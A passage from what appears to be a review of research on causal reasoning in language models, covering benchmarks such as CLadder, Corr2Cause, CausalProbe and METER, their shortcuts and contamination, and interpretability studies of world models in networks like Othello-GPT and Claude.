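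The most direct test of the parrot idea used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from it and wrote each in five wordings, both in the correct direction and reversed. To decide whether an arrow belonged in a graph, a program found the stored sentence closest in meaning and checked whether it was a correct or a reversed one. This lookup had higher F1 scores than asking GPT-3 directly on four of the six graphs, so GPT-3's answers on this task required no more than imprecise recall. However, the lookup often got directions wrong. For example, it matched a statement about driving style and fuel to the reversed sentence that a lack of fuel causes driving.

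### Pearl's revision and Tiehen's objection

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview with his co-author Mackenzie, Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observations alone cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information, which a program could cite without seeing the underlying data. The restrictions between his levels of causal reasoning therefore no longer held for such systems. He compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from books.

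Pearl tested ChatGPT on the firing squad problem, asking what would have happened if one soldier had not fired. It first digressed about the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it gave the right answer and the reason for it, which Pearl graded A+. But he said that ChatGPT had no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge. He predicted that it would not generalize, and would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

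This was partly correct, since a conversation leaves ChatGPT's weights unchanged and so teaches it nothing lasting. The stronger reading, that a language model cannot apply a familiar structure to unfamiliar things, was already doubtful for very simple structures. In tests by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented words without worked examples. Nobody had written that Quab causes Blaong before the test, so GPT-4 must have used the statements in the question. The firing squad is harder than a chain because it involves a common cause and two shots that are each enough to kill.

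Tiehen argues that a program can observe causal words in text even if it cannot observe causes in data. This explains how ChatGPT could earn an A+ from Pearl without violating the theorem. For example, the probability that a text contains a certain counterfactual statement, given that it describes a firing squad, is an ordinary association that a program can estimate by reading. Tiehen adds that ChatGPT's mistakes on such questions were not distinctively causal, so they did not suggest a barrier that later models would fail to cross.

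Tiehen thinks passing Pearl's test would show little, because the program would still rely on what other people wrote. He likens this objection to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the 1830s, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

Most people know that smoking causes cancer only because they were told, so learning from other people's words can't by itself rule out causal reasoning in a language model. Pearl responds that people are born with a template for causal models, which they update with what they learn. If so, the useful test is whether a system can apply what it has read to a case its sources did not cover. Pearl's firing squad example is now a poor test of this because his book, in print since 2018, explains the answers.

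### News from after the training data

Chi and colleagues distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from a model's weights or the text in front of it, from "level-2" reasoning, which derives new causal knowledge. They suspected that language models were capable only of level 1. To try to prevent models from answering by recall, they built a test, CausalProbe-2024, from articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between January and April 2024, after the training data of the four models they studied had ended. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, each with a short background passage. The hard version includes false cause-effect pairs meant to mislead. All four models did much worse on it than on COPA.

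| Model | Training data ended | COPA | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard | Drop from COPA to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Sept 2022 | 75% | 62% | 57% | 19 points |
| LLaMA 3 8B | March 2023 | 94% | 72% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sept 2021 | 95% | 73% | 67% | 28 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | Aug 2023 | 99% | 76% | 69% | 30 points |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how new the material is. To check for bad questions, they gave 260 of the hard ones to three volunteers each. For 232 of them, at least two volunteers answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 73% on those 232, so bad questions explain only a small part of the drop.

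COPA and CausalProbe differ in more than age. COPA's items are one-sentence events with two choices, while CausalProbe's hard questions are about complicated public affairs and include deliberately misleading answers. Isolating the effect of freshness would require running the same procedure on old articles and comparing the scores, which Chi and colleagues did not do. They did run a statistical check for familiar text, based on the assumption that predictable text is more likely to have been in the training data. The CausalProbe text was more predictable to the models than COPA's, so the check does not support the freshness explanation. The case for freshness therefore rests on the publication dates, which show that the models could not have memorised the articles but not that this is why they did badly.

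Newer models have largely solved the hard questions. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) used a screened selection of them and put solved examples in the prompt, so high scores were somewhat easier to get than in the original study. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, scored 100%. When a key name was replaced with an invented word, GPT-5.1 scored 99% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 100%. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 news is now in the training data.

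Exposure to the articles during training cannot easily explain all the results. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini also scored 100%, and OpenAI says their training data ends in October 2023, before any of the articles appeared. Some later material could have entered during the final stages of training, but the simpler explanation is that these models read and reason better than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus did. If so, most of the 2024 drop reflected the limits of those earlier models on harder questions, and it does not follow that language models are confined to level 1.

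In the same study, GPT-5 wrote a chain of causes leading to the answer to each question, then a corrupted version, and the models had to judge whether a given chain was valid. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.1 scored 56%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 59% and xAI's Grok 4 77%. The people who checked these items agreed well with one another, so vague questions are not an obvious explanation for the errors. A model that picks the right cause every time but cannot tell a sound explanation from a corrupted one may be choosing answers because they fit the passage. There are no comparable scores for the models of late 2026.

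Li and colleagues also found that average scores across all their tasks rose when they replaced real names with invented words, and took this as a sign that models rely on remembered facts when the names are real. For GPT-5.1, however, the entire rise came from one task, sorting answers into four grades of reliability, on which the human checkers agreed least. When judging causal chains, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower with invented names (54%) than with real ones (60%).

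### What recall explains

A model can score high on COPA and the Tübingen pairs just by recalling facts it has read, such as that burnt food sets off smoke alarms or that high places are cold. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much such tests depend on knowledge of particular things by replacing every noun in CRASS and in e-CARE, a larger test in the style of COPA, with a placeholder such as X₁. Nine large models from 2024 to 2026 had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy fell by an average of 30 points on CRASS and 18 points on e-CARE.

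Yu and Zhou conclude that such models show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure once the familiar words are removed. That conclusion is too strong for these two tests. Without the nouns in the smoke alarm question, a reader learns only that something went off and has to choose whether the speaker lit a second thing or burnt a third. A person would struggle with it too, because the question never stated a causal structure and most of the information was in the nouns.

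Models can't recall the answers to questions about invented words or about events that happened after training, so they have to take the facts from the prompt. This may still require little reasoning, because a news report often says outright that one thing caused another. A model can then choose the right cause by reading carefully, which Chi and colleagues would also count as level 1. The chains of invented words do require an inference, but only the simplest one, that causes of causes are causes. A question that tests whether a model can do more, such as adjust for a confounder, has to supply enough structure and numbers for a person who knows nothing about the subject to work out the answer.

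## Test questions that supply the causal structure, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and two groups of co-authors published CLadder and Corr2Cause, two large collections of such questions. In both, a program writes the questions and calculates the answers, so the program can produce new questions that no model has memorised.

### From a graph to a question

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, describe how CLadder's generator builds an item.

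1. It picks a story, a small causal graph and a type of question.
2. It sets the probabilities in each mechanism, which completes the causal model.
3. It calculates the answer, always yes or no, from that model.
4. It fills in sentence templates that give the background, the arrows, some of the probabilities and the question.

A typical question based on the treatment example would describe the causal links between severity, treatment and recovery, give the share of severe cases and the recovery rate for each combination of severity and treatment, and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely. A solver would have to recognise severity as a confounder, apply the adjustment formula and compare the adjusted recovery rates of 70% and 55%.

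The ten types of question cover all three of Pearl's levels. They include questions about the overall probability of an outcome, the effect of an action, and whether the people who got a treatment would have done better without it. Jin and co-authors also released versions with invented words for the variables and versions whose causal arrows contradict common sense.

Early results were poor. Yu and Zhou cite 2023 scores of 62% for GPT-4 and 44% for Meta's LLaMA, where random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4's score rose to about 70% when a prompt had it write down the graph, the type of question and the formula before calculating. Clarke and colleagues later generated 9,866 new items and gave them to a range of OpenAI models. The models that could reason at length before answering got more than 90% right.

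| Model | Answering at once | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 94% |

Corr2Cause instead tests whether models can infer causal relations from statistical ones. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, including independence given other variables, and then gives a claim such as "A directly causes C". The claim is valid only if it is true in every causal graph that fits the list. The generator finds the answer by using d-separation to group the graphs that imply the same independences.

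For the two coins and the bell, the list would be "A correlates with C, B correlates with C, A is independent of B". Only one graph fits this list, so the claim that A directly causes C is valid. If all three variables correlate and A is independent of C given B, the claim that A directly causes B is invalid, because the list fits both the chain from A to B to C and the fork in which B causes A and C. Items have up to six variables, which allow about 3.8 million graphs without loops, so a solver needs a procedure like the PC algorithm.

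In the original Corr2Cause study, GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 0.29, not far above guessing. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached about 0.95 after training on Corr2Cause items. But the trained models did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the items. Variable names don't affect which causal graphs fit, so the models had learned something specific to how the training items were written. This finding applies only to those models and that training, and doesn't show how a current reasoning model would do.

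### Answers that do not need the graph

Clarke and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that high scores on CLadder may not reflect causal reasoning. First, many questions about the effect of an action give the probability of the outcome without the action and then with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. Some items list seven probabilities, but the first two are enough.

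This rule is not valid in general. In the treatment example, 70% of untreated patients recover and 58% of treated ones do, so the rule wrongly classifies the treatment as harmful, when it raises the recovery rate by 15 points. The rule would give the right direction if the first two numbers were the rates for severe cases only (30% and 50%), since the treatment helps both groups. But it could still fail with a treatment that helps severe cases and harms mild ones. The rule works so well on CLadder that the generator must produce very few items of either kind.

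Clarke and colleagues found other regularities by reading the generator's code. One type of question is about collider bias, the false link between two causes that appears when cases are selected by their shared effect. The right answer is always that one cause does not affect the other, so a solver only has to notice whether the question contains a "not". In the "easy" version of CLadder, each story also tends to have a fixed direction of effect, so recognising the story can be enough to answer. The "hard" version reverses these directions.

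Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to test how well such patterns predict the answers. It received the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, some comparisons and products of these, and whether the text contained phrases such as "less likely" or "overall". None of these features describes the arrows. The forest got 87% of new questions right, more than any of the GPT models that answered immediately.

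Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues took four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder and scored between 52% and 64% before training. After training on 2,000 public CLadder items, all four scored above 80% on newly generated ones, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The models ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning surface features.

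Commercial models have had plenty of opportunity to do the same. Jin and co-authors released over 40,000 items along with the generator, and copies are now available in many public places. Generating new test items does not remove this kind of contamination, because the new items contain the same regularities as the old ones.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the items and gave the shortened items to five frontier models. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the first probability, the second, or all of the numerical information, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they had expected.

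Finally, Clarke and colleagues deleted one word or symbol at a time and ran each altered question 100 times. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but it almost always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly only 8% of the time. Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score well on CLadder because they have learned its generator's surface patterns.

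### How much the shortcuts explain

Models may be reasoning about causes even though removing the graph has only a small effect, because the graph can often be inferred from the numbers. Suppose an item gives recovery rates for severe and mild cases, with and without treatment, and a single figure for the share of severe cases. The single figure suggests that treatment does not affect severity. If the item involved a complication of the treatment instead of severity, it would have to give the complication's frequency separately for treated and untreated patients. A statistician given only the numbers could usually guess the right formula in the same way.

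A missing number should not reduce accuracy to 50%. If a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, then when one is missing and the other is 90%, the missing one is smaller nine times out of ten. Someone who guesses that the missing probability is smaller when the known one is above 50%, and larger when it is below, will be right 75% of the time on average. Even with all the numbers removed, the story can suggest the answer. Most people would say that smoking makes lung disease more likely, and in the easy version of CLadder that answer is often correct.

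About 15% of the items do not depend on probabilities. They are questions about collider bias, whose answers depend only on the phrasing, questions about which of two methods of analysis is correct, and questions with definite rules, like those of the firing squad. A solver who got all of these right and tossed a coin for the rest would score 57%. A model's above-chance score on items with a missing probability therefore does not show how it solved the intact items, which it may have reasoned through correctly.

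The scores for separate types of question are more informative.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, at once | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 97% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 95% | 70% |
| Counterfactuals with definite rules | 49% | 70% | 94% | 93% |

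The forest does no better than chance on counterfactuals with definite rules, so its features cannot explain how GPT-5.5 gets 94% of them right. The forest is almost perfect on two other question types, and the reasoning models do worse on them. If those models had learned the generator's patterns, these questions should have been the easiest for them. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 30% of the collider-bias questions wrong, although the word "not" indicates the answer.

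The forest's failure shows only that its features do not work on the counterfactuals. A language model trained on thousands of them might have found subtler patterns. The overall scores of the four trained models do not show whether this happened, since a model could reach 94% while guessing on every one of these counterfactuals.

GPT-5.5 scores 24 points higher on these counterfactuals when it can reason first. This also suggests that it isn't relying on shortcuts, since a surface pattern should work without reasoning. The word-deletion tests used questions about the overall probability of an outcome. GPT-5.2 gets 75% of these right when it answers immediately and 99% after reasoning, so its 8% accuracy on one question of this type probably reflects answers given without reasoning.

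GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94% or 95% on each of the four public versions of CLadder that Clarke and colleagues tried, including those with reversed effects, invented words and arrows that contradict common sense. So it was not relying on what usually happens in such stories. It could still have been comparing the first two probabilities, which works whatever the variables are called.

Clarke and colleagues are right that a high total score on CLadder does not show that a model can use a graph to correct misleading numbers, because too few questions require it. Their stronger conclusion is that the models probably succeed by using patterns learned from the question generator. This explanation fits the quick answers better than the answers of reasoning models.

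### A test on which every model scores 50%

Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names and similar wording. The commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, all scored between 49% and 52%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. The four open models scored about 50% before training on 4,000 CLadder items and between 59% and 72% afterwards. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

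However, the result fits poorly with the idea that commercial models get their CLadder scores by learning the generator's patterns. Learning those patterns helped the forest and the open models on CounterBench, so it should have helped the commercial models too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models do not seem to rely on the same features as the forest.

It is also odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do equally badly. A hard test usually still separates weak models from strong ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93% on CLadder's own counterfactuals with definite rules. The answer key cannot be random, since the forest predicts most of it. The models may have given nearly the same answer to every question, which would score about 50% if half the right answers are "yes".

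The models may also have understood the questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key. For example, "A causes B" does not specify whether B can happen without A, but the answer to "Would B have happened without A?" depends on that. The prompt probably matters as well. Clarke and colleagues required one-word answers from the commercial models, while CounterBench reports much higher scores with a method that guides models through repeated reasoning and backtracking.

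Researchers could help explain the scores by counting how often each model answers yes, giving a sample of the questions to people, and recalculating the answers with a separate program under each plausible reading of "causes". Without these checks, a score of 50% is weak evidence of whether the models can reason about counterfactuals.

### New names and opposite answers

Another way to detect shortcuts is to change a question's words but keep its structure. Yu and Zhou did this with 1,500 CLadder items, using the same placeholders as for CRASS and e-CARE. Unlike those tests, CLadder specifies which variables affect which and gives the probabilities, so the altered items are still solvable.

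Renaming lowered average accuracy on intervention questions from 62% to 54% for five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy hardly changed on association questions, where it was already close to chance. The drop was largest for stories with familiar causes, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. Renaming made almost no difference in items that already used invented words. Some of the models' answers had evidently come from prior knowledge about vaccines and smoking. Nine larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, lost 7 points on average.

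But Yu and Zhou scored the models on their immediate yes-or-no answers. The small models were also only 12 points above chance on the original intervention questions, so they had little causal reasoning to lose. GPT-5.5 with reasoning answers 94% of the items with invented words correctly, so a strong model that can work through the question does not need familiar names.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during monsoon season (no), and the second is whether monsoon season will cause both more umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will always be wrong. Other pairs reverse the answers, so the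 form of a question does not reveal its answer. For example, more typing practice does improve typing speed during a city's budget week, but the budget week causes neither the extra practice nor the faster typing.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 1,000 questions for each of three structures.

| Training | Confounders | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
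| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Answers with causal explanations | 89% | 69% | 86% |

They interpret the second row as a sign that the model relied on similar wording, but relying on wording alone would have given it a score close to zero. The scores suggest instead that training on answers taught it almost nothing.

Explanations in the training data helped a great deal, but the benefit was easy to disrupt. Adding the same irrelevant sentences before each one lowered test accuracy by 16 points on average. The drop was 9 points with a method that gradually stops training the model to reproduce the explanations.

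Unlike CLadder, CausalFlip does not specify which variables cause which. The model must already know, for example, that monsoons lead people to buy umbrellas, and then distinguish a common cause from a direct effect. A wrong answer may come from a failure at either step.

### Causes in a passage of text

Most descriptions of causes outside textbooks don't include a list of arrows or probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. In one passage, a patient's blocked artery goes untreated for four hours while the heart muscle dies. The first question is what cut off the blood supply to the heart, and the passage states the answer. The second is what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and the third is whether finding the blockage at the first screening would have reduced the damage.

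| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 87% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 87% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 91% |

With five options, guessing would score 20%. Finding a stated cause takes only careful reading, and the 4-billion-parameter model does it as well as one eight times its size. On the other two kinds of question, larger models do much better. Solved examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals to 77%, still well below the human score.

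Each wrong option represents a particular kind of mistake. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a stated cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage (46% of its errors). On counterfactual questions, half its errors were claims with no basis in the passage. In the heart example, it might claim that reopening the artery halves the death rate.

To limit how much models could answer from memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three language models, including GPT-5, classified as causally unrelated when given the pair without its passage. This makes the test harder for models that would classify the pairs similarly, and Li and colleagues did not apply a similar filter based on people's answers. But the filter on model answers cannot fully explain why scores drop from questions about stated causes to questions about counterfactuals, because all three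 questions concern the same pair of events.

The answer key is a more serious concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the correct answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, and people then edited them. Some of these answers may depend on assumptions that the passage does not state. In the heart example, finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage only if doctors had then treated it. Most people assume they would have, and people's score of 91% shows that they usually agree with the key. But a model can lose a mark for not making that assumption without having reasoned badly.

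Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, separated reading a causal structure from using it. They had language models turn chains of causes into short stories, some of which defied common sense. In one, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes her happier and so improves her thinking. A reader asked whether the job made her happier should say yes. Three graduate students who saw only the stories identified the correct causal order in more than 98% of 150 sampled stories.

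GPT-4o did well when a story's events came in causal order and agreed with common knowledge. It did much worse when the story told the last effect first, especially if the story was long. It also struggled when the story contradicted common knowledge. Asking it to reason step by step did not fix either problem.

It did help to ask GPT-4o for a story's whole causal graph and then have a simple program follow its arrows to answer the question. The table shows the results for chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. A language model wrote the sentences in one version, and the other used sentences from the original web pages.

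| Story | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Program using GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, fits common knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Generated, contradicts it | 67% | 73% | 99% |
| Original sentences, fits common knowledge | 91% | 89% | 98% |
| Original sentences, contradicts it | 52% | 58% | 93% |

So GPT-4o could usually extract the right structure but did not use it when answering. In the tests with invented chains, when GPT-4o received both its own graph and the story and had to answer by itself, the improvement disappeared for stories told in reverse. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone, because it shows the model understood the text well enough to answer.

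Some of the errors on the original sentences may be reasonable, since the sentences came from unrelated pages. In one story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are then the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence was clearly about accidents in general, so a careful reader might reject the link. Yamin and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the experiment would be worth repeating with current reasoning models.

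### Controls for a sound test

The most useful questions would be ones where the answer depends on the causal graph. The treatment example provides a pair of questions, one where the third variable is severity and one where it is a complication of the treatment. The records are the same but the correct answers are opposite, so a model that ignores the graph can get both right only by luck. If the test counts a pair only when both answers are right, a model that just compares the first two probabilities gets no credit. Without the description of the graph, the correct answer should become "cannot tell", which the test would have to offer as an option.

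Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a generator and all its output private, so that developers cannot train on it even by accident. Where that is not practical, they suggest comparing language models with a simple program trained on the public items. The comparison should be separate for each type of question, because the random forest's average of 87% obscures that it is perfect on collider bias but useless on counterfactuals with definite rules.

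The answer key needs two checks. A second program, written independently, can catch errors in the calculations. People who see only the text can find questions with more than one reasonable reading, which a program that already has the graph will miss.

Tests that change names should include models that solve the original items reliably, since the score of a model barely above chance can't fall much. They should also report results with and without time to reason, because the two can differ by more than 20 points. For passages of text, it helps to collect both the model's graph and its answer, because a wrong graph shows that the model misread the passage, while an answer that contradicts a correct graph shows that it failed to use the graph properly.

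## Looking for causal structure inside networks, 2022 to 2026

GPT-4o could usually extract the right causal graph from a story but often gave answers that contradicted the graph. Test scores do not show where such an error arises or whether a correct answer came from a shortcut. However, anyone with a network's weights can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and rerun the rest of the computation. Since 2022, researchers have used this method to look for world models, internal representations that let a system predict how its environment changes, including in response to its actions.

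### Reading a variable and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes from an input. They come in layers, each calculated from earlier ones. A probe is a small separate program that predicts a variable from the activations. For example, a researcher might run thousands of games through a network that processes lists of game moves, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict from them which squares are occupied. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain that information.

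A network may not use information that a probe can read from it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its middle layer holds three values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, these are 5, 9 and 4, and the network outputs the 9. Changing the 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, so the network does not use i + j. Someone relying on a probe could wrongly conclude that the network first adds i and j and then adds k, because the probe can read both i + j and k perfectly.

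In an activation intervention, the researcher starts with a hypothesised causal model of the network's computation, in which some variable Z affects the output. They replace the activations that encode Z with those for a different value, let the later layers run, and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. In Pearl's terms, this tests the effect of do(Z=z), whereas a probe measures an association. Researchers can also rerun the same input with only one thing changed, which is impossible with a medical patient.

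Probing and editing both need controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the target, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. An edit may change the output just by disrupting the network, so researchers compare it with random edits of the same size. Even a successful edit cannot show which of two properties the network relies on if removing either has the same effect on behaviour, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out.

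### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The model received only names for the squares where players had moved, never the rules or a picture of the board.

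After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still low, at 0.02%.

Probes could recover the board from the activations. The best one, a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% on an untrained model. Linear probes, which just take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that these linear probes had failed because the researchers chose the wrong variable, and that linear probes do work when trained to classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

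Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the model uses its board, its predictions should then fit the altered position. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average error count from 2.68 to 0.12. They had to edit several layers in a row because later layers partly restored the original disc from the list of moves.

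They repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's strongest result, because the model can't have learned how to handle those boards from examples. It must compute the legal moves from the contents of the squares in a way that also works outside its training data.

### A street map that looked incoherent

Making legal moves does not always require a good model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping any record of the game.

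They looked for the same problem in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. Both almost always gave a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

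Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after either route, because the streets ahead are the same. A perfect score is 1, and the two networks scored 0.10 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so the network's errors did not look like occasional slips.

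In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. Their main intervention "teleports" the taxi. For example, when the taxi is one turn from its destination and should go north, the researchers subtract the activation pattern for its current intersection and add the pattern for another intersection, from which the taxi should go east. If the network uses its map, it should now choose east. In 200 such cases, it chose the right turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% with patterns for random intersections and never without an edit.

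The table compares the two networks. The first three rows are from Vafa and colleagues and the last three from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Valid trips when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 13% | 99.6% |
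| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 15% | 94% |
| Streets that a probe recovers | 24% | 89% |

The two networks predicted the next turn equally well but had learned very different amounts about the city. The random-walk network was larger, but a third network of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, also had a poor map. The training routes therefore seem to matter more than size. A network trained only on efficient routes gets little evidence of where a wrong turn leads.

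Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the random-walk network's mistakes to a failure to track its location. Deep into a long trip, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the patterns for other intersections interfere with it. The test trips typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with about 9 for training trips. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, but it raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the explanation is incomplete. The network would also still give bad directions to a driver facing a detour. Even so, the incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues drew poorly reflected what the network had stored.

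### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and the sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network would learn this law from orbits alone. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

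The researchers then trained the network further to predict the size of the force, using correct values from thousands of systems. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

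The network could do its original task without the law. In these simulations, planets do not affect one another, so each follows an ellipse around its sun. A network can work out the ellipse from past positions and continue it. Only an intervention would distinguish this from using the law, and the training data contained none. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would fly off and never return, but a network that continued the old curve would predict that the planet stayed in orbit.

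In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions it could use. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions.

| Past positions available | Force (R² of probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of probe) |
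|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better than the one given two, so choosing by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that fits curves. Liu and colleagues conclude from probes alone that the two-position network had found Newton's law. However, how far a planet departs from straight-line motion in one short step is roughly proportional to the force on it. A probe could therefore recover much of the force from the network's two inputs and its prediction, even if the network never computes the force as a separate step. The strength of gravity was also the same in every simulation, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. A better test would be to change the supposed force inside the network and check whether the predicted position shifts by the right amount.

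Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of those times, without saying that these 10 numbers were forces. The models' predictions of the force at the other times were mostly poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are much stronger.

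### Steps traced inside Claude

Researchers can list all the relevant variables in advance for a board game, but not for a large language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced work that instead searches for meaningful patterns in the activations of Claude, the company's commercial model, and estimates how these patterns influence one another. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to a particular output.

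In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The pattern for Dallas activated a pattern for Texas, which activated one for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that Claude worked out the state and used it to find the capital, and it is better evidence than Claude's own explanation, which may not match the computation. But the graph of connections between patterns also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

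The example combines two geographical facts, which is much easier than, say, adjusting for a confounder. The method also has gaps. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for tracing other companies' open models, Anthropic says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

### Changing one thing in a video

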